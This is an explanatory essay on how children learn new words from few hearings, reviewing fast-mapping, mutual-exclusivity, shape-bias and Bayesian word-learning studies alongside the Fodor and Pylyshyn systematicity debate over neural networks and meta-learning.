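# Rapid compositional word learning in children and relational generalisation in neural networks

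## What does it take to learn a new word and use it at once?

Rapid compositional word learning is the ability to learn a new word from one or a few encounters and immediately use it in phrases the learner has never been taught. Psychologists study this ability in children, and computer scientists test for it in artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, illustrate it with the verb "skip". A child who has learned how to skip can also understand "skip backwards" and "skip around a cone twice" without being taught either phrase.

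Children usually say their first words around their first birthday, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and literate adults know about 30,000 to 60,000 words, so a child must learn at least a handful every day. Nobody could also teach the child every combination of those words, because a thousand verbs and a hundred ways of modifying them already make 100,000 phrases.

The "skip" example involves several abilities, and a learner can have some without the others. The child has to link a sound to a meaning, at least roughly. The child also needs extension, which means applying the word to things other than the example it came with. A child who learned "skip" from a brother in the yard should recognise it when a stranger does it on a pavement, slower and in boots. "Skip backwards" requires the child to combine the new word with one they already know.

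"Twice" means doing an action and then repeating it, whatever the action is. A child who has only ever clapped twice and jumped twice has to apply the same pattern to skipping. This is relational generalisation, which means applying a pattern between items to new items.

Even linking a sound to its meaning is hard, because a single situation fits many meanings. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" in the presence of a rabbit. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing won't settle the question, because anyone pointing at the rabbit is also pointing at its parts and its present stage. Lecture slides on language acquisition from MIT OpenCourseWare add other candidates, including dinner, something cute, a thing that hops, and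 a rabbit but only until 2021. Similarly, an adult who crosses the yard saying "skip" might be naming a gait, or hurrying, or having fun, or heading for the gate. More examples rule out some of these meanings, but never all. So any learner, child or machine, must already favour certain meanings, for example by taking new words as names for whole objects. With a word like "of", there is nothing to point at.

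### Parts and wholes

Philosophers and linguists study combination under the name of compositionality, which means that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. "Skip backwards" is compositional, but "kick the bucket", in the sense of dying, is not, because knowing "kick" and "bucket" doesn't help you understand it. The idea is often called Frege's principle, after the logician Gottlob Frege, although Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Frege to chatGPT* that Frege never formulated it. His student Rudolf Carnap did, with artificial languages in mind. Researchers started to treat compositionality as a hypothesis about what happens in a speaker's mind only after Noam Chomsky's work on syntax in the 1950s and 1960s.

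That hypothesis needs separate evidence, because a speaker may not use the structure that a language has. Russin and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a tiny language has ten names and ten predicates, giving 100 possible sentences. One speaker has learned the twenty word meanings and a rule for joining them. Another has learned all 100 sentences as unanalysed wholes. The two behave identically on those 100 sentences. Both then learn one more sentence, Fz, which contains a new name, z. The speaker with the rule understands Gz and Hz at once, while the other has only learned a 101st sentence. Evans's z plays the same role as "skip", and most tests of neural networks in this field use the same design.

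Two more terms, systematicity and productivity, come from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They call a capacity systematic when the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others made of the same parts. They contrast native speakers with a tourist who memorises a phrase book and could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Productivity is the further ability to handle expressions longer or more complex than any met before, in principle without limit.

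Fodor and Pylyshyn note that systematicity is a property of grammar, not vocabulary. The phrase-book picture is about right for vocabulary, since knowing "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer". So a child has to learn "skip" as a separate item, but shouldn't have to learn "skip backwards" separately.

### What a neural network is

Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing against neural networks as models of the mind, a research programme known as connectionism. The basic machinery is simple, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives a standard account of it. A network consists of many units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and each connection has a weight, positive or negative, that fixes how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and usually squeezes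 the total into a fixed range:

*a*ⱼ = *f*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of a sending unit, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to unit *j*, and *f* is the squeezing function. Numbers go in, pass through layers of "hidden" units, and come out as an answer. Since all the units do much the same calculation, what a network can do depends mostly on its weights.

Training adjusts a network's weights, which start out random. A training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It usually calculates these shifts by backpropagation. The aim is for the network to also give correct answers to inputs that were not among its examples, and with enough repetitions it may. But this typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds of adjustment, whereas a child who sees one odd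 two-wheeled vehicle and hears it called a "Segway" has learned the word. Weight adjustment therefore seems unlikely to explain how anyone learns "skip" in an afternoon.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument concerns the systematicity of thought rather than the speed of learning. Its premise is that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They expected the same of animals, so that a creature able to learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. This premise doesn't require anyone to understand infinitely many sentences, so even someone who finds unlimited productivity far-fetched can accept it.

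They explain this pattern by proposing that thoughts share parts. If the mental representation of "John loves the girl" literally contains representations of John, of loving and of the girl, arranged by a rule, then a mind that has it also has everything it needs to think "the girl loves John". Symbol systems such as logic and programming languages work this way.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the 1980s lacked representations with parts. A researcher may label one node "John loves the girl" and another "the girl loves John", but the network doesn't use the labels. Neither node has parts, and training could produce one without the other. Breaking a thought into features, such as John-agent, loves and Mary-patient, doesn't record which features belong together. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would activate the same six features as the belief that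 John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally. Finer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", remove the confusion but require about as many basic features as there are sentences.

They therefore concluded that a network that works by association alone is not an adequate model of the mind. They allowed that a network can implement a symbol system, as a computer's circuits do, but then the explanation lies in the symbols, and the network is only the hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for connectionists, who must either leave systematicity unexplained or explain it by building a language of thought, in which case they have no rival theory to offer.

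Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that nothing about networks as such makes them behave systematically. People often take this as a prediction that no network ever could, but Fodor and Pylyshyn say outright that one could build networks that contain a node for "a stands in relation R to b" only if they also contain a node for "b stands in relation R to a". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference with a language of four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could use this language perfectly with a plain list of the four. But if every mind that speaks it turns out to have all four sentences, a list doesn't explain why none has only three. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, also read the 1988 claim as one about what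 association can guarantee by design.

This makes the challenge hard to settle by experiment. A perfect test score shows that some network can be systematic, which nobody disputed, and a poor score shows only that one way of building and training a network didn't produce systematic behaviour. Experiments can, however, show how readily such behaviour appears and how far it extends.

### The replies

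Lake and Baroni sort the counterarguments into two groups. The first holds that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed to sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which are grammatical but nearly impossible to follow. Paul Smolensky, another connectionist, argued that a word contributes differently in different contexts, so "coffee" in "can with coffee" differs from "coffee" in "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that the hard sentences overload memory (people easily follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat"), and they conceded that it is uncertain exactly how compositional natural languages are. The claim that people are less systematic seems right as far as it goes, but it only reduces what a model has to explain, because even patchy systematicity needs an explanation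 if everyone has it.

The other replies argue that networks can be more systematic when they have a richer design. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already made many attempts to build structured representations into networks. The best-known version, Smolensky's, uses one list of numbers for the filler, such as John, and another for the role, such as agent, and binds them by multiplying the two together. John is then the same filler in different roles in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", which comes close to having real parts. Smolensky agreed, as Goodale and Mascarenhas note, that it takes considerable ingenuity to make a network do what symbol systems do almost automatically.

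Several philosophers, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects, have denied that symbol systems are automatically systematic. Depending on its rules, a symbolic program can accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this but answer that such a program needs an extra, arbitrary rule to create the gap. If so, symbol systems are systematic by default, though not guaranteed to be, whereas networks become systematic only if something makes them so.

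Strong systematicity, the stricter of the philosopher Robert Hadley's standards for success, requires a network to handle "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" never appeared as a subject in its training. For a new verb, the equivalent is to handle "skip around a cone twice" after encountering "skip" only on its own.

### Transformers, and three ways to learn

Most networks now given such tests are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. Lake and Baroni observe that transformers have features Fodor and Pylyshyn did not anticipate in their arguments. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains the parts for non-specialists. Networks work on numbers, so each word is first converted into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Training moves the embeddings of words that occur in similar contexts closer together, so "age" ends up near "epoch"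 and far from "coffee". Some relations between words can also be expressed as arithmetic. Subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the embedding for "queen".

Early systems gave each word one fixed embedding, a list of numbers, and the simplest way to represent a sentence was to average its words' embeddings. Averaging ignores word order, so "a law book" and "a book law" get the same representation. A transformer instead uses self-attention. For each word, it calculates how much every other relevant word in the input should count and mixes in their information accordingly. "Skip" in "skip backwards" therefore gets different numbers from "skip" in "skip lunch". The transformer actually works on tokens, which may be fragments of words (GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into three), so a language model can process an invented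 word that has no entry of its own in the vocabulary. A large language model is typically a very big transformer trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token.

Such a model can learn a word in more than one way. In weight learning, the word appears in the training text and the training program adjusts the stored weights, much as in 1988. In in-context learning, the weights stay fixed and the examples appear in the input. Experimenters often use a nonce word, an invented word such as "dax", so that nobody can know its meaning beforehand. The input might contain worked pairs, called study examples, that match "dax" with a skip and "jump twice" with two jumps, followed by the request "dax twice". If the network answers with two skips, it has used a word that was introduced moments earlier.

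Meta-learning trains a network to get better at learning. The network trains on many small tasks, each with its own words and meanings. "Dax" may mean skip in one task and something else in the next, so the network has to learn a general way of using the study examples instead of memorising meanings. Methods differ in how they handle a new task. Model-agnostic meta-learning, a well-known version, uses the earlier tasks to find good starting weights, then adjusts those weights on the new examples. Lake and Baroni's version, which they offer as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, puts the study examples and the question into a single input and leaves the weights frozen. Goodale and Mascarenhas think "pretraining" would be a better name for this version.

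A child learning "skip" doesn't fit under any one of these headings. The child needs few examples, as in in-context learning, but can still remember the word next week, which in a network would require changing the weights. The child has also had plenty of practice with other words. Russin and colleagues suggest that large language models have had similar practice, since learning to predict text can work as meta-learning even though nobody set it up as a series of word-learning tasks.

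## How much does a child learn from hearing a word once?

The best-known evidence comes from Carey and Bartlett (1978), *Acquiring a Single New Word*. At a nursery school, a teacher setting up for snacks took a child aside, pointed out two trays and said, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." (Some later accounts say the other tray was blue.) The chromium tray was olive green, a colour the children usually called green or brown. To find the limits of what a young child can pick up, Carey and Bartlett made the conditions hard. Nobody told the child that there was anything to learn, and the child could fetch the right tray without attending to "chromium", just by avoiding the red one. The test came a week or more later, in a different room, with a different adult.

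Nineteen children aged between three years and three years ten months took part. The experimenter asked them to pick out "the chromium one" from nine colours, to name a piece of olive paper, and to say which words on a list were colours. The list mixed "chromium" with real colour words, words like "cold" and "silly", and the nonsense word "tearval", so a child who said yes to everything earned no credit. Ten weeks later the teachers used "chromium" twice more, and the experimenter repeated the tests.

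After hearing "chromium" once, eight of the 19 children picked olive, but so did six of 20 control children who had never heard the word, a difference that could be due to chance. The other tests gave somewhat better evidence. Eight children could do the word-list task, and four of them said that "chromium" was a colour and "tearval" was not. One child called the olive paper "crum". By the second round, 67% of the children in the analysis had changed what they called olive, compared with 27% of controls. A few also said things like "I forgot", which no control child did.

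The individual results are more informative than the averages. Eight children showed no learning on any test. One learned the word fully and called the olive paper "chromium". The rest fell in between. Two decided that "chromium" was another word for green, though one of them had passed every test ten weeks earlier. Three knew that "chromium" was a colour word, and perhaps which colour it named, but still called olive by its old name. Two others had noticed that olive has its own name but couldn't remember it.

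Carey and Bartlett claimed only that about half of the children had picked up something about the word "chromium" from one hearing. Swingley (2010), in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*, points out that fewer than one in ten appeared to have linked it to olive green. The two figures are compatible, since a child who had learned only that "chromium" is a colour would count among the half. Even so, people usually remember the study as a success. *Fast mapping in lexical development*, for example, credits Carey and Bartlett with demonstrating that three- and four-year-olds could learn the meaning of an unfamiliar word.

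Based on an earlier pilot with 14 children, Carey distinguished fast mapping from extended mapping. Fast mapping is the first, partial link a child forms between a new word and a meaning after one or a few hearings. Extended mapping is the slow process of completing that link. For "chromium", extended mapping meant learning that the word names a colour, learning which colour, and no longer counting olive as a kind of green. Many children in the pilot had not got past fast mapping after four months.

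Even the fast part of word learning seems to depend on earlier learning. Children who knew nine or more colour words did no better with "chromium" than children who knew four or fewer, but a dissertation by Mabel Rice, cited by Carey and Bartlett, found that children who knew none learned slowly. Rice taught colour words to 11 such children of about the same age, who needed 85 trials on average to learn to say "red" when she pointed to a red object. Telling red from green took another 430 trials on average, and four of the children still couldn't do it after 1,000. So a child who picks up "chromium" at snack time is probably relying on having already learned, perhaps slowly, that colours have names.

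A partial link can also include grammar. Swingley describes an experiment by Sylvia Yuan and Cynthia Fisher in which 28-month-olds watched a film of two women chatting about events that the film never showed. Some children heard sentences like "Jim is gonna blick the cat", and others heard only that someone "was blicking". A day or two later, the children saw two scenes side by side and were asked to "find blicking". Those who had heard the verb with an object looked more at the scene with two participants. They didn't know what blicking was, but they remembered how the verb combines with other words.

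### How long the first link lasts

Most later researchers made the task easier. The changes Swingley lists are more explicit teaching, short delays or none, only two things to choose between, and words for objects or simple actions. Children do well under these conditions.

*Word learning in children* (Heibeck and Markman, 1987) kept the contrast with a familiar word but tested shape and texture words as well as colour words, with children as young as two. Even the two-year-olds could narrow down the meanings of all three kinds of word, though the children learned most about shape words. A second experiment showed that the teacher doesn't need to say "not the red one" if the situation makes the meaning clear enough.

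In 1997, Lori Markson and Paul Bloom tested what three- and four-year-olds and adults remember about a new object after a month. Participants handled ten objects, six of them unfamiliar, and learned one thing about one of the unfamiliar objects. Some heard its name ("let's use the koba"), others heard a fact about it ("let's use the thing my uncle gave me"), and others saw a sticker placed on it. Everyone did very well when tested a few minutes later. After a month, children and adults could still find the koba and the uncle's gift, but the children placed the sticker no better than chance. Markson and Bloom concluded that children have no memory system reserved for words.

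That is an impressive result for one new word, but the experimenters made clear which object they meant. Haley Vlach and Catherine Sandhofer, who ran a similar test in 2012, also found no long-term memory for new object names in three-year-olds or adults. Holland, Simpson and Riggs (2015), in *Young children retain fast mapped object labels*, tried to resolve the conflict with a much larger sample, 354 three- and four-year-olds in London. Each child took five objects out of a box and heard one new word, "koba". For some children it named an object ("Can you give me the blue koba?"), and for others it named a shape, a colour or a texture ("Can you give me the koba pen?"). Half the children took a memory test five minutes later and half a week later. Three of the five objects were possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right 33% of the time.

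| What "koba" named | Correct after five minutes | Correct after a week |
|---|---|---|
| An object | 71% | 58% |
| A shape | 76% | 36% |
| A colour | 60% | 37% |
| A texture | 49% | 36% |

These figures leave out 50 children who had handed over the wrong object at the start. After a week the children remembered only the object names, which makes the poor results for "chromium" less surprising. Holland and colleagues wonder whether the children ever learned that the colour word referred to a colour. A child who remembers that "koba" went with a particular sock will pass the test after five minutes without understanding that it means teal. They note that testing the word on a new object might settle this.

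### Guessing by elimination

A two-year-old who is shown a ball and a whisk and asked for "the dax" will usually choose the whisk. The child already knows a name for the ball, so "dax" probably refers to the other object. This tendency to assume that a new word names something the child has no name for yet is called mutual exclusivity, and it lets a child make a sensible guess when nobody points at anything.

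Psychologists disagree about the reasoning behind the guess. Children may assume that each thing has only one name. Halberda (2003), in *The development of a word learning strategy*, describes two alternatives. Children may reason that a speaker who wanted the ball would have said "ball". Or they may simply prefer to match new words with new things, without ruling out the ball. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* notes that children can suspend the one-name assumption, for instance when they are learning several names for one object. Infants who hear three languages, and so several names for most things, may not make the guess even when they understand more than 200 words.

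Mutual exclusivity makes memory harder to measure, because a child can give the right answer by elimination without remembering the word. The control children who picked olive for "chromium" had never heard the word, but olive was a natural guess because it was the sort of colour they had no good name for. To rule out such guesses, an experimenter has to offer a choice between objects that are all equally new and have all been named before.

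Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, ran such a test. They showed two-year-olds familiar objects together with a new one, asked for the new one by an invented name, and did the same with several more names. The children were excellent at picking the right object, but five minutes later they were very poor at remembering which name went with which object. Working out the answer for themselves wasn't enough for them to remember the names, but they did remember the first four if the experimenter also named each object directly.

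Results are better for slightly older children. In *Rapid fast-mapping abilities in 2-year-olds*, Spiegel and Halberda (2011) tested 72 children with an average age of 30 months. A familiar object and a new one appeared on two screens, a voice said "Point at the glark", and the child had three seconds to work out which was meant. Each child heard six new words this way, once each. The experimenter then showed all six new objects together and asked for one of them. 39% of the children chose correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Among the children who had pointed to the wrong object or not pointed at all when they first heard the word, 28% still chose correctly, which is also better than chance. However, the children waited at most three and a half minutes before the test, so this experiment can't show whether they would have remembered the names for even the five minutes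 used by Horst and Samuelson.

Bion, Borovsky and Fernald (2013), in *Fast mapping, slow learning*, tested separately whether children guess that a new name refers to a new object and whether they remember the pairing later. They filmed children's eyes to measure how much of the time the children looked at the right picture, where 50% means no preference. At 18 months, children looked at the new object 52% of the time when they heard a new name, so they weren't reliably making the guess. At 24 months the figure was 65%. But when the same children later saw two new objects and heard one of the names, they looked at the right one 51% of the time, no better than chance. Children first showed memory for the names at 30 months, when they looked at the right object 59% of the time, and the difference from chance was barely statistically significant. These children had heard each name four times.

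Bad memory doesn't seem to explain this. When Bion and colleagues showed a different group of 18-month-olds each new object on its own while naming it, the children later looked at the right one 59% of the time, matching the 30-month-olds who had guessed for themselves. At every age, children who guessed better also tended to remember better. But some children who showed no sign of guessing by elimination could already say hundreds of words, which makes it hard to argue that early vocabulary depends on it.

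McMurray, Horst and Samuelson modelled how a child can guess a word's meaning correctly but remember it poorly. In their simple neural network, the objects in view compete to be the word's meaning at that moment, while the connections between words and objects change only slightly with each exposure. Even very weak connections can produce a clear winner, so the network picks the right object long before it has learned the name well.

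Working out a word's meaning by elimination doesn't seem to help older children remember it either. In *Where's the Advantage?*, Bredemann and Vlach (2021) compared words that preschoolers of about four had learned by elimination (mutual exclusivity) with words they had learned in other ways. Neither the children nor a group of adults remembered the first kind better.

### What carries over to the next hearing

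If a child learns so little from hearing a word once, they must learn most of it from later hearings, and researchers have long disagreed about what a learner remembers in between. One view is that learners keep a tally of how often each word occurs with each object. Suppose a baby hears "bat" and "ball" while looking at a bat and a ball, without knowing which is which, and later hears "ball" and "dog" while looking at a ball and a dog. "Ball" has now occurred twice with the ball, once with the bat and once with the dog. The correct pairing has the highest count, even though neither scene was clear on its own.

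Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, showed that infants can learn words from individually ambiguous examples. They taught 28 twelve-month-olds and 27 fourteen-month-olds six invented words for six coloured shapes. Each of 30 slides showed two shapes while a voice spoke two words, in an order that didn't show which word went with which shape. The slides took less than four minutes in total. The infants then heard one word at a time while seeing two shapes, and they looked longer at the correct shape. This preference was reliable for four of the six words at each age, and 46 of the 55 infants showed it overall.

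The rival view is that learners make a single guess and keep it until something contradicts it. In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) first tested how well real-life scenes reveal a word's meaning. They took 288 forty-second clips of parents talking to infants, removed the sound and put a beep where the parent had said a particular common word. Adults then tried to guess the word. In 90% of the clips, fewer than a third of the adults guessed correctly. Half or more guessed correctly in only 7% of the clips, and in those the word was always a noun.

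They then showed other adults five clips for each word, with a nonsense word in place of the beep. Some people got one clear clip and four unclear ones. Those who saw the clear clip first gave the right final answer 37% of the time, compared with about 10% for those who saw it third or fifth. If learners kept a tally, the order shouldn't matter, because they have all seen the same evidence by the end. People who saw only unclear clips didn't improve. Those who guessed wrong at first seemed to have kept no alternatives in mind. When the clear clip came fifth, 47% of people understood it if they had a break of one to three days just before it, compared with 22% without a break. Medina and colleagues think the break let people forget their wrong guess and start again.

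The experiments conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Smith and Yu say that their results can't separate the two views, because an infant who guessed wrong and switched when the guess failed would also end up looking at the right shape. Medina and colleagues object that a screen with two shapes on it is much simpler than a kitchen, where a tally would have to cover hundreds of objects, actions and qualities. The objection is fair, but their own learners were university students writing down guesses. Twelve children did a short version of the beep experiment and also found the clear clips easier, but no child took part in the experiments on order. Smith and Yu also suggest, as a compromise, that infants begin with slow association and that what they learn this way makes quick guesses possible later.

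If Medina and colleagues are right about children too, then learning a word from one hearing depends heavily on whether that first hearing makes the meaning clear, and most don't. Vlach and DeBrock (2019) found, in *Statistics Learned Are Statistics Forgotten*, that children also forget words they have learned by tracking which words and objects occur together.

### Words for things out of sight

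Infants can learn something from first hearing a word even when they can't see the object it names. Luchkina and Waxman (2025), in *Semantic priming supports infants' ability to learn names of unseen objects*, tested 134 infants, half of them 12 months old and half 15 months. Northwestern University's *By 15 months, infants begin to learn new words for objects* describes the procedure. The infants first heard familiar words such as "apple" and "banana" and saw the matching pictures. Then they heard a new word, such as "kumquat", while its picture stayed hidden. Finally, they saw two unfamiliar objects, such as a kumquat and a whisk, and a voice asked where the kumquat was. The 15-month-olds looked longer at the kumquat, but the 12-month-olds showed no such preference. The older infants had never seen anything paired with the new word, so they must have got a rough idea of its meaning from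 the words around it.

This is fast mapping at its most partial, something like "kumquat is one of those". The result also rests on a small sample. The 67 fifteen-month-olds were divided among three conditions, with 23 in the main one, and they took part online from home. It is unclear why the younger infants failed. Waxman suggests that they didn't know enough of the familiar words to use them as clues. The Harvard Gazette's *Out of sight but not out of mind* (2025) gives other possibilities, including short attention, limited memory and an inability to picture an object they have never seen. Earlier research had put the ability at 19 to 24 months, and it may start even before 15 months. A conference abstract on the same question is titled *Twelve-month-olds can imagine objects they have never seen and learn their names*.

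## How does a child decide what else a new word names?

The children who learned "koba" only had to find an object they had already seen. Extending a word to new objects brings back Quine's problem. A child who learns "cup" from a blue plastic cup should accept a china cup and reject a blue plastic plate, but the word could also refer to blue things, plastic things or things to drink from.

### Extending names by shape

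In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed that two- and three-year-olds who heard a new name for an unfamiliar object applied it to other objects of the same shape rather than to objects of the same size or texture. Psychologists call this preference the shape bias. The bias also depends on grammar. In later experiments by the same group, three-year-olds extended a new noun by shape but a new adjective by colour or texture (discussed in Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992, *Perception, ontology, and word meaning*). So a child can draw different conclusions about the same object from "this is a dax" and "this is a dax one".

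The shape bias suits a child learning English, since most of the first 300 nouns children learn name things adults would group by shape, such as cups and balls. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) proposed that children get the bias from learning these words. A child learns to call several balls "ball" and several cups "cup", and notices that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped. After enough cases, the child concludes that things with the same name usually have the same shape. The child can then extend the next name correctly after one example, and should learn new words faster.

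To test this, Smith and colleagues tried to give the bias to children too young to have it. Sixteen 17-month-olds took part, and eight came in to play once a week for seven weeks. In each session, the child played with four pairs of objects. The two objects in a pair had the same shape and the same invented name, such as "zup", but differed in everything else. The experimenter said each object's name at least ten times, and partway through brought out an object of a different shape and said it was not a zup.

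In week eight, the experimenter held up a zup and asked for another. The child could choose from three new objects, one with the same shape, one with the same colour and one with the same texture. The trained children chose the object with the same shape 88% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. A week later, they took the same kind of test with new names and new objects, and chose the matching shape 70% of the time. The eight untrained children were close to chance on both tests, at 36% and 34%.

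The training also seemed to change what the children learned at home. At the start and again in week eight, parents filled in a checklist of words their child could say. The trained children gained 41 object names on average and the untrained children 14. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they gained.

Parents who watched the sessions may simply have started naming more things at home. A second experiment addressed this possibility with 24 children in three groups of eight. One group had the same training as before. Another heard just as many names, but two of the names went with a colour and two with a texture. The third played with the same-shape pairs without hearing them named. All three groups learned what their own pairs had in common, but only the first extended new names by shape (65% of the time, against 34% and 32%). Children in that group also learned object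 names faster than the others.

Groups of eight are small and parents' reports are a rough measure, but the pattern appeared twice, which is encouraging. It also fits what happens without training. Nursery World's *Shape and the first hundred nouns* summarises a study in which Lisa Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith tested eight children every three weeks, starting when they could say fewer than 25 nouns. As the children learned more nouns, they paid more attention to shape when deciding what else a new noun named.

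### Attention to shape, or a clue to kind?

Smith and colleagues explain the bias as learned attention. Children have learned that shape usually matters when an object is named, so hearing a name now draws their attention to shape. Other psychologists think that a child assumes a name refers to a kind of thing, and relies on shape because it is usually a good clue to kind. The two explanations make different predictions when shape is a bad clue. A child who has only learned to attend to shape should still go by shape, while a child who is looking for the kind should ignore it.

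Lagarrigue and Thibaut (2025), in *Successful comparisons in novel word generalization*, describe an experiment by Dedre Gentner and Laura Namy. Four-year-olds saw an apple, heard it called a "dajo", and had to decide whether a banana or a balloon was also a dajo. Most chose the balloon. Other four-year-olds saw two round fruits, both called "dajo", and most of them chose the banana, although seeing two round examples gave a child who was only matching shapes, if anything, more reason to choose the balloon.

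Children also stop relying on shape when they have some idea what sort of thing they are looking at. In an experiment by Jane Macario, three- and four-year-olds tended to group unfamiliar items by colour when the experimenter introduced them as food, and by shape when she introduced them as toys. If an object has eyes, young children rely more on its texture. These results are easier to reconcile with learned attention, because eyes or the word "food" could be further learned cues. Jones and Smith trained young children to extend names for objects with eyes by shape and texture together.

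The banana is harder to explain that way. But the other side has trouble explaining the balloon, since four-year-olds presumably know that balloons aren't food. Children seem to start with shape and look further only if something prompts them, such as a second example. Looking past shape takes some effort. Lagarrigue and Thibaut tested 240 four- and five-year-olds on words where the obvious property was the wrong one. Children who were better at switching between rules also did better with the words, whereas vocabulary size made no significant difference.

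The training experiments don't settle whether a name serves as a cue for attention or children take a shared name as evidence that two objects are of the same kind. Children who played with the pairs but heard no names didn't acquire the shape bias, which fits both explanations equally well.

### How broad is the word?

Even a child who is sure that a word names a kind of thing has to decide how broad that kind is. If someone points at a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) models this choice with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence.

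In their model, each possible meaning is a hypothesis, *h*, which is a set of things the word might cover. The prior, P(*h*), is how plausible the meaning seems before the learner sees any examples. The likelihood, P(*X* | *h*), is how probable the examples *X* would be if *h* were the right meaning. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, then divides by the total for all the hypotheses so that the results add up to 1:

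P(*h* | *X*) = P(*X* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σₕ′ P(*X* | *h*′) P(*h*′)

To get the likelihood, Xu and Tenenbaum assume that examples are random picks from the things the word names. If the word covers |*h*| things, each has a 1/|*h*| chance of being the one picked. For *n* examples, the likelihood is therefore

P(*X* | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

provided that they all belong to *h*. If any of them doesn't, the likelihood is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. It favours narrow meanings over broad ones, and every further example that fits both makes the advantage bigger.

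Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose there are 10 Dalmatians, 100 dogs (including the Dalmatians) and 1,000 animals (including the dogs). The learner expects most names to be about as broad as "dog", so the priors are 0.05 for Dalmatians, 0.90 for dogs and 0.05 for animals. After one Dalmatian, multiplying prior by likelihood gives

- Dalmatians: 0.05 × 1/10 = 0.005
- dogs: 0.90 × 1/100 = 0.009
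- animals: 0.05 × 1/1,000 = 0.00005

"Dogs" accounts for 0.009 of the 0.01405 total, or about 64%. With three Dalmatians, the learner cubes each fraction, and "Dalmatians" rises to 98%.

| What "fep" means | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians | After three dogs of different breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 36% | 98% | 0% |
| Dogs | 64% | 2% | over 99.9% |
| Animals | 0.4% | under 0.001% | under 0.01% |

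To decide whether a poodle is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the meanings that include poodles. The total is about 64% after seeing one Dalmatian called a fep and 2% after seeing three.

Xu and Tenenbaum's learner changes its estimate after those three examples because seeing only Dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence if the word covered all dogs. A learner that only ruled out meanings would have no reason to change its estimate, because the examples are also consistent with "dogs". Tallying what occurs with the word wouldn't help either, because every Dalmatian is also a dog and both meanings would score perfectly.

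The priors matter as much as the size principle. If every possible set of things were equally plausible as a word's meaning, the best hypothesis would always be the set containing only the examples seen so far, and the learner would never extend the word to anything new.

### What people do with one example and with three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested these predictions on 22 university students and on two groups of 36 children aged three to five. Participants helped a puppet who spoke a different language and wanted, for example, all the "feps". They saw one or three feps, then judged which of a set of other objects were also feps. The objects were animals, vegetables and vehicles, and the table uses dogs as the example for all three. The figures for children come from the second group.

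| Examples | Adults: other dogs | Children: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 40% | 9% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 91% | 75% | 4% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 88% | 87% | 62% |

As the model predicts, both adults and children extended the word much more narrowly after seeing three dogs of one breed than after seeing one dog. The first group of children dropped from 31% to 13%, even though they had the harder task of picking freely from 24 toys. For the second group, the experimenter asked about ten objects one at a time. She also named the single example three times, so that every child heard the word equally often. The difference remained, so the children must have been tracking how many different objects had the name, not just how often they heard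 it.

Adults and children differed most after a single example. Adults usually took the new word to name the whole middle-sized category, such as dogs, which psychologists call the basic level. Children did so less than half the time. Xu and Tenenbaum's full model estimates the size of each category from how dissimilar its members look to adults. Its predictions matched the adults' choices almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99) once Xu and Tenenbaum made basic-level meanings ten times as plausible. The change didn't improve the correlation with the children's choices, which was already 0.91. So adults' preference for the basic level may come from years of hearing how people use names.

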